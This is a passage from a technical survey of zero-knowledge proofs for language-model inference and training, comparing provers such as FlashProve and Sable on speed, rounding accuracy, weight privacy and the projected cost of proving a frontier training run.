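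The other two models show that the number of active parameters, those used for each token, is a poor guide to proving time. Qwen3-32B, also dense, took 121.8 seconds for 4,096 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active parameters, took 84.7 seconds. Solberg calculates that FlashProve needs one-sixth to one-eleventh of the time per active parameter and token that Sable needs on this model, even though FlashProve also hides the weights. With dense models, Sable is about as fast as FlashProve by the same measure. Solberg is comparing Sable with a rival, but the result favors the rival, and both teams have published their code.

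### VerInf, Attestable and the comparison

Anthropic's report also compares FlashProve with two other provers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), the report states that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, or about 51 seconds per token. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would be more than 5,000 times as fast. This comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic is describing a rival's older system, and the hardware may have differed.

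The company Attestable claims speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the lower figure is for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. It adds that Attestable labels the system an alpha version, and that there was nothing outsiders could rerun as of 12 August 2026.

The claimed speed is at least plausible. Multiplying tokens per second by active parameters gives about 1.8 trillion for FlashProve, 1.4 to 2.1 trillion for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B, and 1.6 trillion for Attestable, so three teams working separately report similar throughput per GPU. However, outsiders cannot check what Attestable's proof covers, and a prover can be fast because it omits part of the computation.

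*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves random samples of ordinary floating-point inference. Despite its name, the paper is by an independent researcher, not Anthropic's team.

| System and model | Prover's hardware | Proving speed | What the proof covers | Baseline and ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 110 tokens/s | One token by default; optionally every token of a reply, by a looser test | vLLM processing prompts in 8-bit numbers: 72 to 94 per GPU |
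| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens/s | Whole reply, including random choices and stopping | Solberg's integer server: 50; SGLang in 8-bit numbers: about 90 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 tokens/s (company's figure) | – | – |
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.02 tokens/s | – | – |
| FlashProve-Next, Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 450 s for 153 samples | Random samples of the computation | – |

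### One token or a whole reply

By default, a FlashProve proof takes a window of up to 1,024 tokens and shows that the next token is the one the committed model ranks highest. Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed. This is expected because attention makes the last token depend on all earlier ones, so the prover has to account for every position anyway.

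A single checked token is weak evidence about the rest of the reply. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model that produces the same token as the advertised one 70 percent of the time. Checking one random token would miss the substitution 70 percent of the time, while checking 20 would miss it less than once in a thousand, assuming the positions are independent. A customer who cares about the whole reply therefore has good reason to request the optional check, which adds almost no overhead.

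However, the optional check is less strict at each position. It scores the tokens and accepts a reply that stays within configured limits, even if some tokens are not the model's highest-ranked ones. As Ticong points out, passing this check does not establish how the provider generated the text. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as valid.

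Most chatbots draw each token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. If the server chose the random numbers itself, it could try many of them and keep the reply it liked best. In Sable, the numbers come from a seed that depends on the prompt, the weight commitment and a random string from the customer. For each token, the proof shows that the server used the right number and picked the corresponding token.

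Suppose three candidate tokens have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the random number falls 62 percent of the way through the range. The weights total 10, so the program computes 6.2 and rounds down to 6. The first token covers positions 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 and 9, so the second token is the only valid choice. A server can still refuse to answer until the customer's random string gives a favorable seed. Solberg suggests counting refusals for each prompt, or sending the string only under a commitment that requires the server to answer.

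In Sable, a reply may end only at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. DeepProve, which Gailly and colleagues developed at Lagrange Labs and three universities, also covers whole replies.

With Sable, the customer must see the entire input, including any instructions the provider adds before the customer's text. If the beginning of the input is hidden, the verifier rejects the proof because it proves a different statement from the one being checked. Many commercial chatbots use hidden instructions, so their providers would have to reveal them or use a different proof system.

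### The accuracy price of integer inference

FlashProve and Sable prove inference on an integer version of the model because floating-point results are not exactly repeatable, and one changed token can alter everything after it. But the integer version rounds more coarsely, so its output differs from that of the model the developer trained.

Sable scales each row of numbers that enters a matrix product by a single factor and rounds each entry to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest entry is 1,000, the program divides the row by 8, which turns 1,000 into 125 and 3 into 0, so one large value can cause many small ones to round to zero. To reduce this loss, Solberg applies a random rotation, built into the weights in advance, that spreads large values across the row.

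Even so, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original rank different tokens first at 13.7 percent of positions in WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is 8.3 percent higher. Solberg traces about a third of the gap to the 8-bit numbers in attention. Choosing the scales in attention separately for each group of heads removed 53 percent of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 percent for Qwen3-32B, without adding computation to the proof.

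According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit one at 6.8 percent of positions on one set of WikiText-2 passages and 9.4 percent on another. These figures look better than Sable's but come from a different model, so they don't show which rounding method is more accurate.

The differences don't necessarily make the model less useful, since the alternative token is often just as good. Both Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's team ran no such tests, according to Solberg. A customer who wants good answers could probably accept a loss of that size. A safety evaluator might not, because the provider would no longer be serving exactly the model that the evaluator tested.

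The differences matter far more to a provider who serves the floating-point model and wants to prove its replies afterwards. Anthropic's team compared 192 stored floating-point replies from Maverick with the integer model's first choices, and Ticong reports that none matched at every position. This is unsurprising, because with agreement at 93.2 percent of positions, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. A model's own replies are presumably easier to predict than Wikipedia articles, but even with 99 percent agreement, only 37 percent of 100-token replies would match throughout.

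The provider can therefore either accept the looser check on floating-point replies or serve the integer model to everyone, which may slow down the service. Solberg's ratios of 50 and about 90 imply that the integer server takes about 1.8 times as long as SGLang on the same request. Part of that gap surely comes from the maturity of SGLang's code rather than from exact arithmetic, but the slowdown would affect every request, proved or not.

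An honest provider may also be unable to produce a proof. The integer model in Sable is undefined whenever an intermediate value leaves its allowed range, and the prover then stops. The customer can confirm that this happened by running the integer model if the weights are open. Otherwise, the customer cannot tell whether the prover failed for this reason or the provider is refusing to give a proof to avoid being caught cheating.

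### How proofs can reveal the weights

Each Sable proof reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and an observer can combine the parts from many proofs. The error-correcting code turns a column of 2²³ weights into 2²⁴ numbers, any half of which are enough to recover the column. The numbers are in 2²² groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups. After T proofs, an observer has seen an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the numbers. This fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, after which the observer can recover all the weights with ordinary linear algebra.

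One GPU working at Sable's measured speed would produce that many proofs in about 20 days. At 6.4 cents each, they would cost around $1,200, a trivial sum for a competitor who wants to steal a frontier model, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models with public weights. Batches also create a privacy problem. The verifier of a batch needs all of its prompts and replies, so a provider could not combine different customers' requests in one proof without revealing each customer's prompts and replies to the others.

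For an open model, the Verifier can also repeat the computation. Sable's integer model gives identical results on every machine, and running it takes about a fiftieth as long as proving the run. The proof is therefore mainly useful to a customer without a large GPU, or when many people want to check the same reply but only one party should have to do the heavy computation.

FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can cover at most 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. At the measured speed, one GPU would take almost five years to reach this limit, while a thousand GPUs would take less than two days. The provider would then need another 39 minutes to make a new commitment, which is a minor overhead, but someone would have to confirm each time that the weights have not changed.

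Infobae reports that the proof reveals the model's architecture, and that the time needed to produce it might leak information about the weights. Anthropic's current version does not address this possible timing leak. Since a closed provider would have to answer requests from strangers for months, it seems unwise to deploy the system before someone has measured how much the timing reveals.

### Proving samples of the ordinary model

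Song proposes a method that avoids the integer model. The server runs as usual in floating point and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The prover later commits to this record and proves only a random selection of blocks. Each check starts from the block's recorded input, so rounding differences do not build up from layer to layer, and the tolerance only has to cover the rounding in one operation.

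If a fraction σ of the computation is false, k samples detect it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. In the default setting, σ is one half, and the prover takes 105 samples from each of three pools. A response that is half false then escapes detection in one pool with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song uses so many samples because a dishonest provider can retry in private until the selection misses the false parts. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would succeed with probability of only about 2⁻⁴¹.

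The scheme allows any cheating below the threshold, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering the threshold to one tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, which multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song replies that realistic cheating is rarely so subtle. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block of that response wrong.

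Song describes a worse gap, in which a provider sets the internal values for the prompt to zero after the sixth of 80 layers. Every later block is still consistent with its inputs, because it computes correctly from the zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70 percent of the work of processing a prompt, while the check would count only about 4 percent of the computation as bad. Song considers the trick too exotic to defend against in this version, partly because its only purpose would be to fool the proof. That is a weak reason, because a dishonest provider would want to fool the proof. Nobody has measured how much the trick would harm the replies, and it may harm them enough for customers to notice.

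In tests on honest computation across five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix computation and 1.96 million rows from other operations. The speed is not yet competitive. Proving 153 samples for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds, whereas Sable proved every layer of a model about 50 times as large in 92.5 seconds on a GPU of the same generation. Song also proved a check on a live server running Qwen3-30B-A3B in 1.49 seconds, but that version reveals the weights it samples. There is still no formal argument that the main prover's latest version hides these weights.

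### From open models to closed frontier models

The benchmarks show that proving inference is possible for a model with 400 billion parameters, which was far from obvious when zkLLM stopped at 13 billion. They are less informative about how much computation a frontier model would require, because that depends on details that developers keep secret. Maverick's total size overstates the computation proved per token, since each token uses only a twenty-fifth of the parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to the active parameters, FlashProve would process only about 4.4 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model of the same total size. A 1,024-token request would then take almost four minutes of H100 time, compared with nine seconds for Maverick.

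That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because doubling a matrix's width and height quadruples its weights but only doubles its outputs, which are what the prover has to round and commit to. However, FlashProve does not support dense models, so nobody has timed it on one. One can say only that the factor for a frontier model is likely to be in the tens or low hundreds if its architecture resembles the ones tested.

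Longer texts are a more serious obstacle. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens, which is shorter than many prompts, and customers give frontier models entire books and code repositories. Sable has reached 16,384 tokens. If attention grows as the square of the length, extrapolating Sable's measured times to 131,072 tokens gives almost four hours for one sequence. The server's own attention work would grow at the same rate, but the overhead ratio would probably get worse because attention requires so many lookups.

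Anyone can download an open model such as Maverick or Qwen, recompute the commitment and check that it matches the published weights, provided the commitment scheme permits this, as Sable's does. Customers of a closed model can't make this check because they don't have the weights. If the provider supplies both the commitment and the proof, the customer learns that the same model answered each time, but not which model it was. Ticong therefore stresses that the commitment must come from a trusted party that vouches for the model. A safety institute that tested the model could do this, but it would have to check during the tests that the answers came from the committed weights.

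Such proofs could still be very useful to governments. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic post saying that they "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". A regulator that had approved one model could, for instance, require a company to prove that it was serving that model and not a more capable successor. However, proofs of individual replies would not reveal a successor that the company used only internally, because nobody outside would receive its replies.

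Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its Claude services, and the repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. At the measured ratios, proving one in a thousand requests, chosen at random, would add 7 to 9 percent to the GPU time for processing the prompts. But the provider would not know in advance which replies it had to prove, so it would still have to serve the integer model to all its customers to pass the strict check.

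## Where prover time and memory go, and how fast costs are falling

Solberg's per-unit estimates imply that lookups and commitments take most of the time in a language-model proof. Profiling checks such estimates by timing each part of a running prover. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared the time and memory that six proof systems needed for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. In 2026 Xia and colleagues profiled six provers on much larger models, using A100 GPUs with 40 and 80 GB of memory. zkLLM and DeepProve prove inference, and VeriLoRA proves fine-tuning steps. The other three ran smaller jobs: one transformer block (Expander), one perceptron block (ZKTorch), and small networks trained with added noise for privacy (VeriDP).

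The study does not include FlashProve or Sable. Its language-model provers all use elliptic-curve commitments over 256-bit fields, so the profile mostly describes the previous generation of provers.

### Shares of proving time

Witness generation here means recomputing the model in field arithmetic to obtain every intermediate value. A dash means Xia and colleagues give no separate figure.

| Prover and job | Witness generation | Commitment and opening | Sumcheck and lookup |
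|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7B inference, 1,024 tokens | 32% | Opening 36% | – |
| zkLLM, 7B inference, 2,048 tokens | 44% | Opening 26% | – |
| VeriLoRA, 7B fine-tuning, 64 tokens | 4% | Opening 47% | Lookup 27–39% |
| VeriLoRA, 7B fine-tuning, 2,048 tokens | 16% | Opening 26% | Lookup 27–39% |
| DeepProve, 0.27B inference on a GPU | 3–6% | Commitment 18–25%, opening 5–9% | 45–63%, not separable |
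| Expander, one transformer block | About 0 | 2–6% together | Sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch, one perceptron block | 14% | Commitment 56% | – |

No category is the largest in every prover, and the order can change within a single prover as the input grows, because only some of the work grows with it. In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the model's fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The weight openings' share of proving time therefore fell from 30 percent to less than 5 percent.

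A category's share of proving time also limits how much a Prover can gain by speeding it up. If witness generation took no time, zkLLM would still need 56 percent of its current proving time at 2,048 tokens, so it would be only 1.8 times as fast. Xia and colleagues cite Chimera, a GPU program that made sumcheck almost eight times as fast but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times as fast.

Sable's breakdown of prover time varies less with the number of tokens. Based on Solberg's per-layer timings, the pass that contains the sumchecks and lookups takes about 64 percent of the time at both 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. The initial commitments and final openings split the rest almost equally.

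Xia and colleagues also timed seven kernels, the basic operations on which provers spend their time. Encoding data with an error-correcting code used about three quarters of the A100's memory bandwidth, so faster memory would speed it up. Sumcheck used at most 59 percent of the bandwidth but issued integer instructions about as fast as one of the chip's pipelines allows. Lookups used no more than 5 percent of the bandwidth, because threads spent much of their time waiting for one another during a batch of field divisions. A GPU that improves in only one of these respects will therefore speed up only part of a proof. The limits also depend on the implementation. In Sable, the large sumcheck rounds for lookups use 83 to 88 percent of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

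### Memory as a capacity limit

Moving data between the GPU, main memory and disk took at most 8 percent of proving time in every case Xia and colleagues measured. Memory capacity was a bigger problem because a proof can't run without enough of it. Proving one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 45 GB of GPU memory by VeriLoRA's own count and 56 GB by outside monitoring. Both figures exceed the 40 GB on the smaller A100, but the 80 GB version finished the proof in 327 seconds.

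DeepProve ran out of memory on the 40 GB card while committing to a far smaller model, with only 0.27 billion parameters, because the model's vocabulary table was so large. On the other machine, its main memory use rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. Xia and colleagues could not use it to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration.

Recomputing the witness instead of storing it adds little to Sable's proving time. The prover computes each layer's witness three times, once to commit to it, once to prove it and once to answer the final queries. Each computation takes about 42 milliseconds for 4,096 tokens, so over 64 layers the three take about 8 seconds, or 9 percent of the proving time. An earlier version made two more passes over every layer, and removing them saved between 8 and 12.5 percent.

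Sable works on one layer at a time, so its peak GPU memory does not grow with the number of layers, but it does grow with sequence length. The peak is 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384. The 96 GB card ran out of memory on a sequence of 32,768 tokens, and also on eight sequences of 4,096 tokens in one proof. A model with wider layers would run out of memory on shorter sequences.

### How much engineering removed from zkLLM

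Xia and colleagues tested how much time ordinary software improvements would save. They made four changes to zkLLM, one after another, and timed the proof of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 tokens.

| Change | Effect on proving time |
|---|---|
| Keep the prover running instead of restarting it for each stage | −2.3 s |
| Use Pippenger's algorithm for the elliptic-curve sums in openings | +1.3 s |
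| Keep the data as integers during witness generation | +2.2 s |
| Keep intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk | −1.3 s |

The total went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The three large openings took about as long as before, and the three small ones took a third longer. Pippenger's algorithm saves work on large sums by grouping curve points into buckets, but the buckets add a fixed amount of work. The change to witness generation had saved 4.8 seconds on the other server, so whether a change saves or adds time can depend on the machine.

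This is one sequence of changes to one program, and Xia and colleagues do not claim that it shows the limit of what software can achieve. Their test version also has a security gap, since the proof still passed when only the weight values were altered. Fixing this might make the program slower.

At 4,096 tokens, Sable spent much of its time launching thousands of small GPU tasks, so Solberg recorded the launches for one layer and replayed them for the others. This cut proving time from 133 to 106 seconds. At 16,384 tokens, it saved only about 1 percent because the GPU was already busy almost all the time. Solberg also lists several plausible changes that gave no gain, such as limiting the registers each thread may use.

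### A normalized cost series

Dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by billions of active parameters makes it roughly comparable across models of different sizes.

| System, model and GPU | Calculation | Seconds per billion active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B, A100 | 803 / (13.0 × 2,048) | 0.030 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 / (32.5 × 4,096) | 0.00069 |
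| Sable, same model, four sequences together | 253.1 / (32.5 × 16,384) | 0.00048 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B, RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 / (3.3 × 4,096) | 0.0063 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 223 / (16.15 × 24,576) | 0.00056 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B, H100 (company's figure) | 1 / (31 × 53) | 0.00061 |

Sable's computational cost on a dense model is lower than zkLLM's by a factor of 40 to 64, depending on the length and number of sequences. FlashProve's is lower than zkLLM's by a factor of 54.

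Some of this improvement comes from hardware. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many general-purpose cores as the A100, and they run at a higher clock speed. Dividing by 3.5 leaves a factor of 11 to 18 for the higher clock speed and better protocols and software. This split is approximate because work limited by memory bandwidth does not speed up with the number of cores. Unlike zkLLM, Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights. Dropping zero knowledge cannot be the main reason for the improvement, though, because FlashProve hides the weights as zkLLM does, and in Solberg's cost model the RTX PRO 6000 is about equal to one H100.

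The starting point of the series is also uncertain. When Xia and colleagues ran a later public version of zkLLM, one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens. All 32 layers would take 25.5 minutes, or 0.107 seconds per billion parameters per token, which is 3.5 times the published figure. With that starting point, the improvement from zkLLM to Sable at 4,096 tokens would be about 150-fold instead of 43-fold.

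Their overhead ratio for the same run seems too low. They report that proving one layer takes 249 times as long as the plain computation, which implies that the plain computation takes 0.19 seconds. An A100 could run the whole model in that time at about half its rated speed. They probably compared one proved layer with all 32 layers of the plain model. If so, the ratio for proving the whole model would be nearer 8,000.

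Small models distort the series because fixed overhead is spread over few parameters. Solberg notes that zkGPT timed zkLLM at 15.8 seconds on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) without stating the number of tokens. Even with 1,024 tokens, that would be 0.12 seconds per billion parameters per token, four times the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model. Mixture-of-experts models also distort the series, because the work for attention and the weight commitment does not shrink when each token uses fewer experts. This is partly why Sable's figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B is nine times its figure for the dense model.

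Security levels differ too. Sable's soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ relies on a puzzle that forces a cheating Prover to compute about 2³⁰ hashes before each attempt. Without the puzzle, the error would be about 2⁻⁷³ per attempt. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable claims 100 bits of security but publishes no analysis that outsiders could check.

### Where further savings could come from

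Much of the recent fall probably comes from moving from 256-bit fields to 31-bit or 64-bit ones. Sable and FlashProve use small fields on whole models, but neither isolates the effect of the field. The closest thing to a controlled test is Expander's proof of a single transformer block, which took about 14 seconds with a 254-bit field and 9.3 seconds with a 31-bit one, but that test also changed the commitment scheme from elliptic curves to hashes. Xia and colleagues found that, on the A100, memory bandwidth limits multiplication of long lists of numbers in both kinds of field. A small field is therefore faster for this operation mainly because its numbers take up fewer bytes.

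Until recently, provers did not use tensor cores. TensorZKP, a 2026 system, builds field arithmetic out of low-precision matrix products and reports a 36-fold gain over ordinary GPU code. It reports no test on a neural network. MORPH does something similar on Google's AI chips, where one kernel ran up to ten times as fast as on an earlier GPU prover and another matched that prover's speed.

Reusing the weight commitment already works on whole models. zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to the weights once, then uses that commitment in every later proof. The prover still has to open the weights for each proof, and merging those openings would save some time on short inputs. On VeriLoRA's longest input, the openings take 5 percent of the proving time, so merging them could save at most that much.

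A Prover can also split a model into groups of layers and prove the groups in parallel. Proofs of neighboring groups use the same commitment to the activations passed between them, which guarantees that each group's input matches the previous group's output. In tests on small but complete models (GPT-2 and three image networks), this made proving up to about seven times faster. Parallel proving shortens the wait but doesn't remove the underlying work, so it would help a customer who needs an answer quickly more than a provider who pays by the GPU-hour.

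Custom chips have the largest advertised speedups but the least evidence from language models. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerators, including GPU programs, reprogrammable chips and designs for new chips. NoCap, a chip design, is reportedly 586 times as fast as a 32-core processor. Only three of the twenty were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional networks for images, and one of those results came from a simulated chip. None of the designs focuses on lookups for a model's non-linear steps. Speedups are also smaller for complete proofs. One reprogrammable chip sped up a commitment scheme's proving by up to 65 times but a complete proof by 3.85 times. Proof systems have also changed so much within a few years that a chip built for one generation could be obsolete before it ships.

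### How far the trend could continue

A 43-fold fall between 2024 and late 2026 is a halving about every five months. That rate is a poor basis for projection because the series has only two dates and much of the fall probably came from changes that can't be repeated. For example, provers have already abandoned 256-bit fields, and a prime much smaller than 31 bits could not hold the model's dot products, which reach 2²⁹. FlashProve's figures are similar to Sable's on dense models, which may mean that provers are approaching a common limit, or just that the two use similar methods.

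Solberg's cost model gives a rough estimate of that limit. It predicts 37.7 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 0.00028 seconds per billion parameters per token. A prover that matched the model's predictions would be about 2.5 times as fast as Sable at 4,096 tokens, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16,384. Even at 37.7 seconds, the proof would take 20 times as long as Solberg's server takes to run the AI model. This is a floor only for the present design on one GPU, because better kernels could reduce the time per operation. However, when Solberg compared three of Sable's kernels with an established GPU library, the library was faster on some tasks and slower on others, and would not have sped up the prover as a whole.

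Going much lower would require fewer lookups and commitments. *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* (Jo, 2026) reports that choosing a simpler activation function does not help much by itself. For one family of lookup arguments, Jo shows that the work per lookup depends on which table entries the Prover reads, not on the function stored there. The size of the table's addresses still matters, and Jo reduced proving time by shrinking them. Sable uses a different lookup argument, but each of its lookups also adds one fraction to the sum, whatever function the table holds.

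Changing the model's design could further reduce the prover's work. Models in which most layers compare each token only with nearby ones would avoid most of attention's lookups and commitments on long texts. Greater accuracy, however, would require more work. About a third of Sable's perplexity gap comes from 8-bit numbers in attention, and Solberg estimates that replacing these with 12-bit numbers would make proofs take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384.

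Faster GPUs will continue to lower the price of a proof, but they also run the model faster. The overhead ratio falls only if a new chip speeds up integer arithmetic, hashing and memory access more than it speeds up low-precision matrix products, or if developers find ways to move more of the prover's work onto the tensor cores.

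## Measured costs of proving training steps

The provers that brought overhead ratios below 100 handle only forward passes through trained models. Each training step also includes a backward pass and an optimizer update that changes the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training "substantially harder" to prove than inference. Nobody appears to have published a proof of a full update to a language model with billions of parameters. Anyone estimating the cost of proving a frontier training run therefore has to extrapolate from much smaller networks, from fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model, or from inference.

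### What a training step adds

For a layer Y = XW with inputs X and weights W, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The backward pass adds two matrix products, XᵀG for the weight gradient and GWᵀ for the input gradient. Sumcheck proves each as efficiently as the forward product, so the extra multiplications matter little on their own.

The extra rounding and committing matter much more. GWᵀ has as many entries as X, and the Prover has to round each one. XᵀG sums over all the tokens in the batch, so it has only one entry per weight, regardless of the number of tokens. The backward pass therefore roughly doubles the number of values per token that matrix products produce. The derivatives of softmax, normalization and activation functions also need their own lookups.

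The optimizer update adds work for every weight. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square. It changes the weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Rounded square roots and divisions are not low-degree polynomials, so the Prover supplies the results and proves them correct. If v is 1,000, the Prover supplies 31 and shows that 31² ≤ 1,000 < 32². To divide 500,000 by 31, it supplies the quotient 16,129 and the remainder 1, and shows that the remainder is smaller than 31. Proving each of these inequalities requires lookups.

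Training also needs more precise numbers than inference. Suppose the Prover stores weights as 8-bit integers and the largest weight in a layer is 0.127, so neighboring values are 0.001 apart. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam typically moves a weight by about a tenth of that gap in one step. Rounding to the nearest value would cancel each update, and the model would never learn. The Prover therefore needs a more precise master copy of the weights, but a 32-bit number does not fit into Sable's 31-bit field unless the Prover splits it into pieces. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether number formats that suit a proof system preserve accuracy in training.

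Finally, the Prover must commit to the new weights and averages after each step, and the next step must start from those committed values. Otherwise, a Prover could submit a million valid steps that do not follow from one another. A million steps would also leave the Verifier with a million proofs to check, unless the Prover uses recursion, where each proof also proves that the previous one was valid. The Verifier then only has to check the last proof, which is short.

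### Full updates to small networks

*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved complete training updates, including the forward and backward passes, for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Its GPU prover took less than a second per batch of 64 small images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset.

The network uses ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For each input z, the Prover commits to its absolute value |z| and to a bit s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. Three equations then cover both directions:

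- z = (2s − 1)·|z|
- output = s·|z|
- gradient passed down = s · gradient received

The Prover merges them into one equation with a random number from the Verifier, so a single check covers all three.

These commitments split the computation at every activation, in every layer and every training step. Each piece can then be proved independently, so Sun and colleagues prove many pieces together, in any order. They stack N matrix products of the same shape and run one sumcheck over the whole stack, so the proof grows with log N instead of N. Stacking doesn't reduce the amount of data the Prover commits to, though.

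Kaizen (2024) adds recursion. *zkLLMPoT* reports that for VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million parameters, Kaizen takes 882 seconds for proving and 218 seconds for commitment per iteration. At that rate, a thousand iterations would take about ten days to prove, excluding commitment. The final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check.

Kaizen therefore needs nearly 900 times as long per step as zkDL for a network with the same number of parameters. This comparison overstates Kaizen's disadvantage, because its network, VGG-11, is convolutional and applies each weight at many positions in an image, so the parameter count understates the computation involved. Kaizen's time presumably also includes the recursion. ZKAudit, which lets auditors ask further questions about the committed data and weights after training, takes 328 seconds per iteration for a network of 3.5 million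 parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT*, neither Kaizen nor ZKAudit has public code, so outsiders cannot rerun their measurements.

### Fine-tuning a small adapter

The experiments on models with billions of parameters all use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, while W has 16.8 million. With one such pair in each of the 32 layers of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, training would change about 4 million numbers, or 0.06 percent of the model.

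The prover commits to the original weights only once and never computes their gradients, which removes much of the work of proving training. It still has to propagate gradients backward through the layers.

VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *zkLoRA*, puts adapters only on the matrices that produce the "values" in attention. It uses plain gradient descent, so the proof of each update doesn't have to cover averages, square roots or divisions. On an 80 GB A100, proving one step on a single text of unstated length took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, so the slowest model took more than 13 minutes in total.

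Liao and colleagues report that verifying a VeriLoRA proof takes under 4 seconds. When Xia and colleagues ran the code with the 7-billion-parameter model, verification took 11.6 seconds for 64 tokens and 39.7 seconds for 2,048. VeriLoRA doesn't use recursion to combine the proofs of separate steps, so a Verifier would need more than a year to check a million steps one after another at 39.7 seconds each.

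The proving times are harder to explain. At 2,048 tokens, Xia's team measured 253 seconds for a whole training step of the 7-billion-parameter model, a sixth of the 25.5 minutes that zkLLM would need for the forward pass alone. A training step includes a forward pass, so proving it should take longer. Opening the fixed weights also took only about a second longer for the 13-billion-parameter model, which has nearly twice as many weights. Perhaps VeriLoRA's proof covers less of the model than a full step does. But the prover allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory across the smaller model's layers, which suggests that it does go through all of them.

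Liao and colleagues' gradient formula for the feed-forward block also omits the term for the residual connection, which should carry part of the gradient around the block unchanged. If the code follows the formula, the proof certifies something other than the model's true gradient.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim much more in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They say their system covers AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shows that each batch came from a committed dataset, and folds all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 MB that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of proving per step on 2,048 tokens for adapters of rank 8 and 16. According to Xia and colleagues, that was on two to four GPUs, and the paper does not give the size of the model. Without it, nobody can convert these times into proving time per parameter. The paper also has long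 passages on Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, which have little to do with proofs. Its numbers deserve little weight until someone reproduces them.

| System and model | Weights updated | Batch | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, 10M parameters | All | 64 images | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen, VGG-11, 10.1M | All | – | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitment |
| VeriLoRA, 3B to 13B | Adapters on value matrices | One text | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitment |
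| Akgül's system, size not given | Adapters | 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 s on 2–4 GPUs |

The largest network in the table with a proved full update thus has about a forty-thousandth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

### An extrapolation to the Llama run

The estimated GPU time for proving the Llama run depends mostly on the starting measurement. Sable's best rate for inference on a dense model was 0.00048 GPU-seconds per billion parameters per token, or 0.19 GPU-seconds per token for 405 billion parameters. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, in line with the operation count, gives 0.58 GPU-seconds per token. At that rate, a step with 16 million tokens takes about 9.3 million GPU-seconds, or 0.30 GPU-years, and all 975,000 steps take about 290,000 GPU-years.

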